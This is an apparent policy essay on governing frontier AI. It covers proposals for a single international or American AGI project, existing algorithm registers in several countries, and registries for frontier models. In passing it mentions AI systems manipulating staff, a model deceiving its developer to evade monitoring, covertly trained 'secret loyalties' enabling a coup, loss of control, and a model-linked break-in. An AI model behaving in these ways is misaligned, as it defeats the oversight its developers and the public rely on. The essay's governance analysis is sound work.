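*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), set out an early plan for a multinational laboratory. The laboratory would be exclusive, so no other institution in the world could develop advanced AI. It would put safety ahead of speed and be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its member states would support it collectively and share the benefits. The plan depends heavily on exclusivity, because a laboratory with competitors would find it hard to go slowly.

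*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first posted in October 2023 ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit, turned the idea into rules with two compute thresholds. Below the "danger threshold", developers would carry on as they do now. Above it, a developer would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above the higher "moratorium threshold", only MAGIC could train a model. Miotti set the moratorium at 10²⁴ operations, roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT at the time. That is a tenth of the level at which the European Union now presumes systemic risk, so a government adopting it today would outlaw training models far weaker than those already on sale.

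Researchers at MAGIC would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would build something stronger only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop. The first products would be scientific, such as medical discoveries, because the consortium could give these to every member at little cost.

MAGIC would also maintain what Miotti calls a kill switch, a system for detecting danger, raising the alarm, and halting a training run or withdrawing a model. National regulators would practise using their own kill switches every few months. In one suggested drill, a government would arrange with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

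Hausenloy and colleagues concede several weaknesses in their proposal besides the limits of compute thresholds. A single laboratory may have fewer good ideas than many, so they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Recruiting from every member state makes secrets harder to keep. Safety research could also backfire, because if a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model leaked, it would make the largest models much stronger.

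They also do not address political feasibility, which is the largest gap. Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the summit, but they did not. The US would have had to stop its own leading companies' frontier work and trust China to do the same.

A later design, from the research group Forethought, gives the US more reason to join. *An international project to develop AGI* takes Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium for communications satellites, as its model. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Votes would follow equity, so the US could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would hold 67% of the votes,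 just enough to meet the voting threshold. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres.

The note's author tentatively favours such a project but has become more hesitant, partly because they increasingly expect ordinary commercial incentives to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

### A centralised American project

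Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralise AGI development, and asks only how to make such a project less dangerous. The report announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI that is smarter than people. It should remain free to leave the race if the evidence shows that it cannot build AGI safely. It should also plan from the start for what happens if it succeeds, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence or provoking an attack.

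Seven safety features put these priorities into practice:

1. **Reporting.** Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. Staff who disagree with a decision can contest it anonymously through a representative.
2. **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run through a designated colleague. That colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses need more senior approval.
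3. **A board.** Congress gives civilian technical experts the power to approve or refuse each larger training run and the use of new models inside the project.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the project follows its own rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Neither manages the risks itself.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It tracks rival countries and prepares for crises such as theft of the weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup from within the project.
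6. **A verification project.** It develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty, because an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden computing.
7. **A plan for automated research.** It limits how far AI may speed up AI research. A thirtyfold speed-up could require thirty times as many hours of human review.

The board is the most important of these for a research model that is never released outside the project. A supermajority of the board would have to approve using the model internally, and again approve giving it wider permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

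Hastings-Woodhouse believes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause. This is awkward for supporters of a national project, many of whom want it in order to reach AGI before China does. A government in a hurry would be tempted to drop the rules that make the project safe.

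### Arguments for and against a single project

Centralisation would address the race incentives that push companies to release models early. A single project would have no domestic rival to lose customers to, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set a single list of reasons to pause. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams within the project could still race each other and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. A monopoly would also remove the competition that pushes companies to publish safety research and expose one another's failures.

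Security is another argument for public ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research which found that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and would get priority for that help. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a very large project might be harder to protect because of the number of people and buildings involved. Governments could instead provide or require the same protection at several companies.

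Supporters of public ownership also argue that the public has a democratic right to share in the gains from AI. Senator Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from knowledge and creative work that belong to everyone, or at least to the millions who produced them. If so, the public deserves a share of the money, but a tax on profits could provide it without putting officials in charge of research.

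One drawback of a single project is that if its leaders misjudge a danger, no independent laboratory of similar ability exists to notice. But every additional project is another chance for someone to build something uncontrollable. Which risk matters more depends on whether the main danger is a rare mistake that outsiders would catch or a common one that any developer might make.

Concentration of power is a more serious objection. Forethought argues that the project would control more resources than any company and would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, leaving everyone else with worse AI. It would also work more closely with the executive, since there is only one president. Few outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve a particular person. Someone with such a model could attempt a coup without the thousands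 of soldiers and officials whose cooperation was once necessary. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to succeed might become a de facto world government if progress were fast enough.

Legislators could write checks and balances into the project, for example by letting companies compete to adapt and sell its models, or by barring it from lobbying. Forethought doubts that these checks would last, because a project with overwhelming power could ignore its founding rules. A company that ignores its customers, by contrast, loses them to a rival.

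Centralising might also alarm other countries. China could merge its own laboratories, try harder to steal the weights or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. This might shrink the lead that was supposed to give the US time to be careful.

Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, though the authors stressed how uncertain they were. They assumed that governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of competition between companies. Congress has yet to pass such rules, which makes the private alternative look worse than they assumed but does not make a state monopoly any safer.

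Opponents in 2026 have made broader arguments against public ownership. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer observes that every revolution in information technology brings calls for far-reaching political control. That pattern is a good reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it doesn't show whether AGI is dangerous enough to be an exception. Sacks was more specific in June, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system.

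### A government that wants surveillance

Suppose a president wants to use an advanced model to read citizens' messages, track their movements and identify likely opponents. A private developer can refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, and can ask a court to protect it from retaliation. Another company may accept the contract, but the government has to find it first, which gives staff, journalists and judges time to object.

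The request would meet less resistance in the project Hastings-Woodhouse describes. The board judges technical safety, not strategic use, so an accurate surveillance system that obeyed its operators could pass every checkpoint. The plan for preventing a coup from within is aimed at a small group seizing the project, not at a president who already controls it lawfully. Whistleblower law protects contractors who report a danger to public health or safety, but mass surveillance may not count as one. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the danger of concentrated power but puts it outside the report's scope.

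Foreign partners would help somewhat. Under the Intelsat design, the US could not on its own deploy a model or set the principles used to train it. But once the members had approved a general-purpose model, Washington's 52% might be enough to decide particular uses. Five of the nine founders also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they might not object to surveillance as such. A statute that forbids certain uses and gives courts and outside inspectors the means to check compliance would offer stronger protection. A public project would need these protections before it had a powerful model, because the executive would have much less reason to agree to them afterwards.

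### A public project that falls behind

A public laboratory might also be slower than its private competitors. Lockwood remarks that six months is a very short time for a government but a very long one in the AI industry. Funding is another problem, because Anthropic and its rivals spend so much on compute.

If the public laboratory exists alongside private companies, falling behind them would be disappointing but tolerable. Officials would still learn how models work, and universities and public services would have a model that no company could withdraw. But somebody else would own the most dangerous model, and the government would need ordinary regulation to deal with it.

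An exclusive project is in a worse position, because its safety depends on having no serious rival. A domestic competitor might stay under the compute cap by using better algorithms and more inference. The government could then order it to stop, but a court would struggle to tell whether the order protected the public or the state's own laboratory. The government could not order a foreign competitor to stop, so the project would have to cut its safety checks, accept second place or negotiate. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers negotiation, which is why the design includes a verification project from the start.

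### What the historical comparisons support

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets, since the US military hid the project's purpose from 1942 to 1946 even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. They leave out that Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb. The project does show that a government can quickly gather scarce talent and money around a defined goal. But it had no private competitor already ahead of it and no customers relying on its earlier products.

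The Manhattan Project's record on restraint is discouraging. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that several of its scientists later blamed their haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. This is why the proposed AGI board would have its own legal power.

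CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, supports the narrower claim that many countries can share equipment too expensive for one. Its members publish their results and do not forbid anyone else to build an accelerator. MAGIC would keep its most important results secret and ban competing projects, so the popular label "CERN for AI" describes little beyond the shared funding. Hausenloy and colleagues also cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers could switch to a substitute that did nearly the same job, but a country that gave up AGI would have no such replacement.

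Public utilities are a more useful model for distributing AI than for inventing it. Regulators have long set prices and guaranteed access for electricity and water, services that change slowly and whose purpose everyone understands. Airbus shows that a publicly backed latecomer can catch up with a private leader, though it took about three decades to overtake Boeing. Forethought mentions Airbus as a model for countries that want to challenge an American monopoly.

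## Algorithm registers already in use

An algorithm register is an official list of automated systems, with a standard entry for each that describes what it does and who is responsible for it. "Algorithm" here covers both machine learning and decision trees simple enough for an official to work through on paper. Governments have kept such registers since 2020, so there is some evidence of how well they work, though mostly for systems far simpler than a frontier model.

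Government-use registers list the systems that public bodies run, so that citizens, journalists and politicians can find out about them. Product registers list risky systems that companies sell, so that regulators know what is on the market and whom to contact. Where release filings are required, a company may not offer its service until the authority has accepted its filing. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), an international survey of government-use lists, includes some that universities and civil society groups publish. These unofficial lists can be informative, but public bodies have no duty to appear in them.

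### Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Dutch national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki announced the first city registers on 28 September 2020. The philosopher Luciano Floridi writes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* that the entries covered what each system did and where, which data trained it, how the city had checked it for bias and other risks, and how people used it. Readers could also send comments and see which department and person were responsible.

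The registered systems were modest. Wray (2020), in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, mentions Helsinki chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about parking and pregnancy, and an Amsterdam programme that monitored parking. Amsterdam also registered a system for tracking illegal holiday rentals, according to Strategic Finance's *Opening a Window on Government AI*. Aik van Eemeren, Amsterdam's head of public technology, promised that the register would eventually include all of the city's algorithms.

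Amsterdam had 69 entries in the Dutch national register on 5 June 2026, more than any other municipality. The register does not show whether these cover all the algorithms the city uses. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 affiliated organisations. Of the descriptions, 41 concern high-risk AI systems, 653 concern "impactful" algorithms, and the rest fall into a residual category.

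A typical entry in the Algorithm Register describes NiZo, a tool that helps the Dutch health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. Providers fill in a form, and a decision tree ranks them. The entry also states that the tool is in use and has had a data protection impact assessment, and it gives the date of its last edit.

Many organisations were slow to register their AI systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the register, but 167 were still experimental and, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* points out, not every AI system had to be registered. The risk ratings are more worrying, because the court warned that organisations had an incentive to avoid the high-risk label, which brings the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. The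 organisations rated 30 systems as high risk.

Parliament pressed the ministries to catch up, and their replies in 2025 showed they were still behind. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2025) reported that it and the asylum ministry had published three high-risk systems and had seven still to publish. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2025), the government had promised in July 2023 that the register would be up to date in 2025, with at least the high-risk algorithms in it. The government's enterprise agency had four algorithms in the register until it set up a taskforce, which identified 38. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the agency had since published 13 in total.

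No law required these bodies to register their systems. In September 2025 the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) considered a legal duty but decided against it for the time being. It relied on the ministries' promise to register their high-risk systems by the end of the year, and asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the entries were complete and of good quality. In June 2026 the ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter on software that selects files for closer checks, still described filling the register as work in progress.

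The register's coverage of local government is even patchier. Maastricht and Zwolle have joined but published nothing, and 22 of the 25 regional health services have not joined. Some of these bodies may have nothing to declare, but readers cannot tell which ones those are. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, said in February 2026 that smaller organisations lag more often because they have little capacity to manage new technology as well as use it.

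This shortage of capacity is also an argument against making registration mandatory. Kok, interviewed for Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*, thinks legislators should first decide what purpose a mandate would serve and whether municipalities could comply, but expects one eventually for high-risk algorithms. Lack of capacity is a reasonable objection for a village that uses two pieces of purchased software, but a poor excuse for a national ministry that has already counted its high-risk systems and not published them.

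### British and American inventories

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. It has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed tier for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records cover the data and technology behind each tool and how officials manage its risks.

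The government published the standard in November 2021, and pilots the next year produced the first six reports, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Ministers said in February 2024 that departments would have to use the standard, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The government then set a deadline, and by spring 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

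The deadline clearly helped, but its scope was narrow. Departments had until the end of 2025 to publish records of the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover their associated public bodies, although the standard is mandatory for many of those too. A department could also meet the deadline even if it had missed some of its own tools when identifying them.

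In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, except for classified and sensitive ones. Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information on every use. The combined inventory of December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies judged that 227 of them could affect people's rights or safety.

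An American entry can have consequences that a Dutch one does not. A White House memorandum of March 2024 required agencies to test and monitor AI that affected rights or safety, and to stop using it if they missed the deadline without an extension or waiver. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept a similar rule for what it calls high-impact AI. Such rules make the inventory more useful because agencies must act on entries in sensitive categories. They also give agencies the same reason as their Dutch counterparts to choose a milder category.

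### The European Union's high-risk database

The AI Act sets up a register of products. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports how the Dutch data protection authority distinguishes it from the registers described so far. The AI Act register focuses on what providers supply, and they must register before they market a system or put it into use. It is also narrower, because many algorithms that affect people are not high-risk AI.

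The registration duty applies to AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, welfare and policing. A provider must enter its name, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and instructions for use. Public authorities that use such systems must also register. Anyone can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control are in a section open only to the authorities. A provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and for a large company the higher figure is the limit.

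The Act also lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk despite its sensitive purpose, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. As passed in 2024, the Act made the provider register the system anyway, so that regulators could see who had claimed the exemption. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. Providers would still have had to write down their reasons and show them to a regulator on request. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, restored the duty in its negotiating position of March 2026.

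The Dutch audit suggests that the list of exemptions is one of the more valuable parts of the database. Organisations that classify their own systems have a reason to classify them as harmless. Without the list, a regulator would have to suspect a particular company before knowing to ask for its paperwork.

Providers were originally due to start registering on 2 August 2026, but the Council's position on the omnibus moved this to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, there will be no real evidence about compliance before 2028. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called the lack of progress in implementing the Act worrying, and wanted regulators and providers to speed up their preparations even if some deadlines moved.

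### China's filings

China has two filing systems, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The older one dates from March 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content in services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. On paper, a provider notifies the CAC after launch, by filing the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. The CAC then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the provider must display.

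Generative AI faces a stricter process under rules that took effect in August 2023. The rules call for a security assessment and a filing, and in practice officials expect a company to complete both before it opens a model to the public:

1. **Testing by the company.** A technical standard of February 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions across 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.
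2. **Submission.** The company sends its assessment, test questions and information about its training data to the CAC's office in its province.
3. **Provincial review.** Officials check the documents and test the model themselves.
4. **National review.** The CAC in Beijing makes its own check. If it accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds a product on another company's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office. The CAC had listed 302 generative services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

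Unlike the Dutch ministries, Chinese officials do not have to chase companies for entries, because companies that want customers must file. But this also lets officials delay or refuse a product. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, so a filing number is weak evidence that a model is safe in other respects. The rules also do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China.

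### Whether anyone uses the registers

Floridi welcomed the city registers in 2020. He argued that if cities were open about their AI and gave residents a way to respond, residents could take part in decisions about it, and the AI would be held to the same standards as other city services.

Cath and Jansen (2021) replied in *Dutch Comfort* that this took too much for granted. The registers covered a limited number of systems, and presenting AI as ordinary city equipment hid the political choice to use it at all. *Dutch Comfort* calls the result "ethics theater" and points to the proven dangers of such systems in the welfare state. A city could describe a fraud-detection system very well in its register even if it should never have bought the system.

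Later evidence mostly supports the critics on transparency. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) found that public organisations disclose information selectively, and that neither watchdog groups nor oversight authorities currently find the registers useful. In the research behind the Dutch letter of June 2026, public agencies said that their decisions do not mention when software has flagged a file for closer checking, so a person whose benefit claim was delayed would have no particular reason to look in the register. That research was small and does not describe every agency, and some agencies are working on telling people when software has flagged their file.

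Australia has had similar trouble with a simpler instrument, the statements that federal bodies have had to publish about their use of AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or contain little of substance. The Dutch team did ask potential readers what they wanted from the Algorithm Register. In January 2023 it spent two days talking to people in two libraries, and a fuller user study followed that spring.

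The critics' case is weaker on whether registers change how organisations behave. Nieuwenhuizen found that registers may discipline the bodies that have to fill them in, and calls the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The Dutch enterprise agency, for example, found 38 algorithms because it had to compile a list, and then set up a process for publishing new ones. The agency now knows much better which algorithms it runs, even if no citizen reads the entries.

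A workshop paper, *The map is not the territory* (2025), treats municipal registers as "transparency gateways". That aim is more realistic than full transparency, since an entry can be useful just by showing a journalist or council member what to ask about and whom to ask. But someone still needs the time to ask and the power to insist on an answer.

### What the record predicts for advanced AI

Weak reporting duties explain much of the missing information, and legislators can strengthen them. Dutch ministries left out systems they knew about because they faced no consequences for doing so. British departments published far more once they had a deadline, and Chinese companies file because they cannot launch otherwise. A register of advanced AI with a deadline, a penalty and an official who checks for missing entries would probably be much more complete than the Dutch one.

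Capacity should also be less of a problem, because only a few companies train frontier models and each would know about any training run that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. However, companies would be more tempted than ministries to classify a system favourably, because they have more money at stake. An authority should expect companies to forget few entries but to argue often about whether a model falls just below the threshold. Requiring them to list the models they consider exempt, as the AI Act did in 2024, would help.

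Any register has other weaknesses, however strict the law. It doesn't show what has been left out, so an authority needs another source, such as inspections, whistleblowers or records of chip purchases, to discover omissions. Entries also depend on how the law defines what must be registered. Dutch agencies may overlook some of their risk-selection tools because they are unsure what counts as one. AI developers would have similar trouble deciding whether a fine-tuned copy, or an old model with new software around it, is a new system. This matters because an agent's abilities can change a great deal while the weights stay the same, as happened in the tests of Astra.

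Public scrutiny would be less effective for a register of frontier models than it is for registers of government algorithms. Much of a frontier register would have to be confidential, like the policing section of the EU database, because details such as the location of a model's weights would help thieves. Outsiders could not then spot what was missing, so the register's usefulness would depend on the competence of the officials who read it.

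None of the existing registers would include an unreleased research model that a company uses to help design its successor. The Dutch, British and American registers cover only public bodies. AI research is not one of the sensitive purposes in the AI Act, and the Chinese rules exempt models that the public cannot use. To cover such a model, the duty to register would have to begin well before release, for example when the company starts a large training run or uses the model in its own research.

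## Registering advanced models, developers and computing power

In spring 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and about four days later she outlined what governments could do during a pause. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that each country keep a confidential list of the largest generative models and ban the use of any model not on it. New York and California have since passed laws that adopt parts of the idea, but neither state has created a list of models.

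### The national registry proposal

A developer would have to register any model above a threshold of size and capability, which the 2023 proposal set slightly above GPT-4. The developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The developer would keep the weights and the training data, and the public would not see the descriptions. The model would not have to pass any test, but a false or inadequate filing would bring penalties, including at least removal from the register.

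Customers would do most of the enforcement. The law would forbid anyone to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model, so a bank that wanted AI services would ask the supplier for proof of registration. Hadfield compares this to employers checking work visas, which they do without a government inspector at each hiring because their own lawyers have good reason to check.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, sets out a longer, more detailed design. Anyone could search a public page to see whether a model was registered, but nothing more. Developers would also get a digital certificate to show customers, similar to the padlock that marks a secure website. The developer of an unregistered model and any business that used it would pay fines in proportion to their turnover. The design exempts ordinary chatbot users because prosecuting them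 would waste public money.

Hadfield calls registration an off switch, because when the office removes a model from the register, the model loses its customers and its developer loses access to banks and investors. The penalty is commercial, so the model could keep running on its developer's own machines. The penalty would be least effective against an unreleased research model, which has no customers to lose. The office could still threaten to deregister a company's products if the company hid such a model, which would deter a company that depends on sales but not one with nothing on the market.

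### What an authority can register

Models are only one possible subject for a register.

| Subject | What could trigger the duty | What the register would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training a frontier model, often combined with a revenue test | Which models the company has and what they do |
| Model | Passing a threshold, release or internal use | Smaller models, and new agent software around an old model |
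| Training run | Planning or starting a run above a compute threshold | How the company later uses the model |
| Data centre | Having enough chips to train a frontier model | What the chips are computing, and runs split between sites |
| Chip | Making, selling or moving an advanced chip | Who rents it, and chips that smugglers have moved |
| Auditor | Offering to check developers' compliance | Developers that never hire one |

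Hardware registers are most useful for finding what companies have left out of the registers of models and developers. CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, proposed that the government track data centres capable of efficiently producing frontier models. The centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards, and customers who rent large amounts of compute would face identity checks. Suppose a registered site has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and reach 10²⁶ in 29 days. If the site runs for a year and its customers register no training run, the authority has reason to ask questions. However, the chips might have been running inference, and unless the hardware reports its own workload, the authority would need records or an inspection to find out.

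The United States briefly planned a register of training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10²⁶ operations, who owned the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. McKernon and colleagues describe a draft rule of September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, including activity expected in the next six months. They thought quarterly reporting was too frequent and preferred two updates a year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

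### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like SB 53, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November.

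The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. The filing gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed and divides the cost of running the scheme among them.

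The statute does not require the filing to name any models, although the office that administers the law can ask for further information. A privately held company must disclose everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded company must disclose only those with 50% or more. Anthropic's sale of shares in November therefore probably reduced what it has to disclose.

The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones if a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

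The new office belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). With so few staff, New York can probably keep a list of a few companies, but it would need many more staff to judge whether those companies had described their models honestly.

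### California's filings

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 but does not create a register. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, and giving an outside evaluator access does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally for years without publishing a transparency report on it.

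The only regular filings that would cover such a model are the confidential summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. They are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have required the assessments to be public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among many concessions to opponents. Legislators also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

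The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In California, the theft of weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Developers there must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases such a risk. A break-in that injures no one, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably be reportable only if it met the deception test.

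### The European notification and California's auditors

The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, this duty can begin before training does. But the Act regulates products, and its preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

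California will also register auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates the registry and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track it together with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verifiers. The auditors will have little work on frontier models under SB 53, because legislators removed its audit requirement. The report that Newsom released on 18 November, with Hadfield among its advisers, recommends compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, which would give the auditors more of this work.

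### An entry for the unreleased model

Suppose the company with the hypothetical research model has revenue above $500 million and offices in New York. It starts training on 1 February 2027 and uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The total passes 10²⁵ on 5 February and 10²⁶ on 13 March, and it reaches 3 × 10²⁶ when training ends on 31 May. On 1 June the company puts 5,000 copies to work on designing the next model. A useful register entry might look like this:

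| Field | Draft entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name and address | Public |
| Status | Frontier model in internal use, no release planned | Public |
| Identity | Code name, version and the earlier models it derives from | Authority |
| Training | Dates, 3 × 10²⁶ operations, main types of data | Authority |
| Weights | Two sites, 40 staff with access, security standard | Authority |
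| Use | 5,000 copies designing a successor; they may run code but not alter their own monitoring | Authority |
| Tests | Results for cyberattack, biology and AI research, and who ran the tests | Authority |
| Stopping | Contacts on duty at all hours, date of the last shutdown drill | Authority |
| Auditor | Name and registration number | Public |
| Last update | 1 June 2027 | Public |

Publishing the status would tell competitors little, because they already assume that every leading company has unreleased models. It would alert journalists and legislators.

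No current law would result in this entry. In New York, the company must register by 1 January 2027 if it has already trained a frontier model. If it has not, it must register before it starts developing this one in the state. The fields the law requires describe the company, so the new model would not change them.

If the company intended to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission by mid-February. Because it plans no release, it would probably argue that the Act does not apply. The Commission could reply that a model that designs the company's next product is essential to that product, but the Act does not settle the point.

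If the company reports every three months, California would learn about the risks of internal use by about the end of August. By then the copies would have been working on the successor for up to three months, and the summary could omit most of the fields above. Under the abandoned federal rule, the company would have disclosed its plans much earlier, in a quarterly report before training began.

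The registry proposals also differ. Hadfield and her co-authors would ban the use of unregistered models, which, read literally, would require this model to be registered by 1 June. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release, so this model would never be registered. They reasoned that early filings are less reliable, since a developer cannot yet report the model's abilities, and that many experimental models never reach the public. They also accepted that a model can do harm before release, through loss of control during testing or theft of its weights, and that governments should eventually examine models during development, as American regulators examine new drugs before clinical trials. The Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so waiting until release to require registration now looks like a mistake.

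### How a compute threshold decays

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. If that pace continues, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8)

operations after t months. The result falls below 10²⁵ after 27 months. A model that only just qualifies as a frontier model when New York's law takes effect could have an equally able successor in April 2029 that falls below even the European threshold.

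Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is quicker. The company could distil its research model into one that takes only 10²⁴ operations to train. California counts the original training run and any later modifications to the same model, so fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold. Its definition does not mention distillation, so a company could argue that the small model is a new one with its own, much smaller total. A 2025 draft of New York's bill covered distilled versions of frontier models if the distillation cost at least $5 million.

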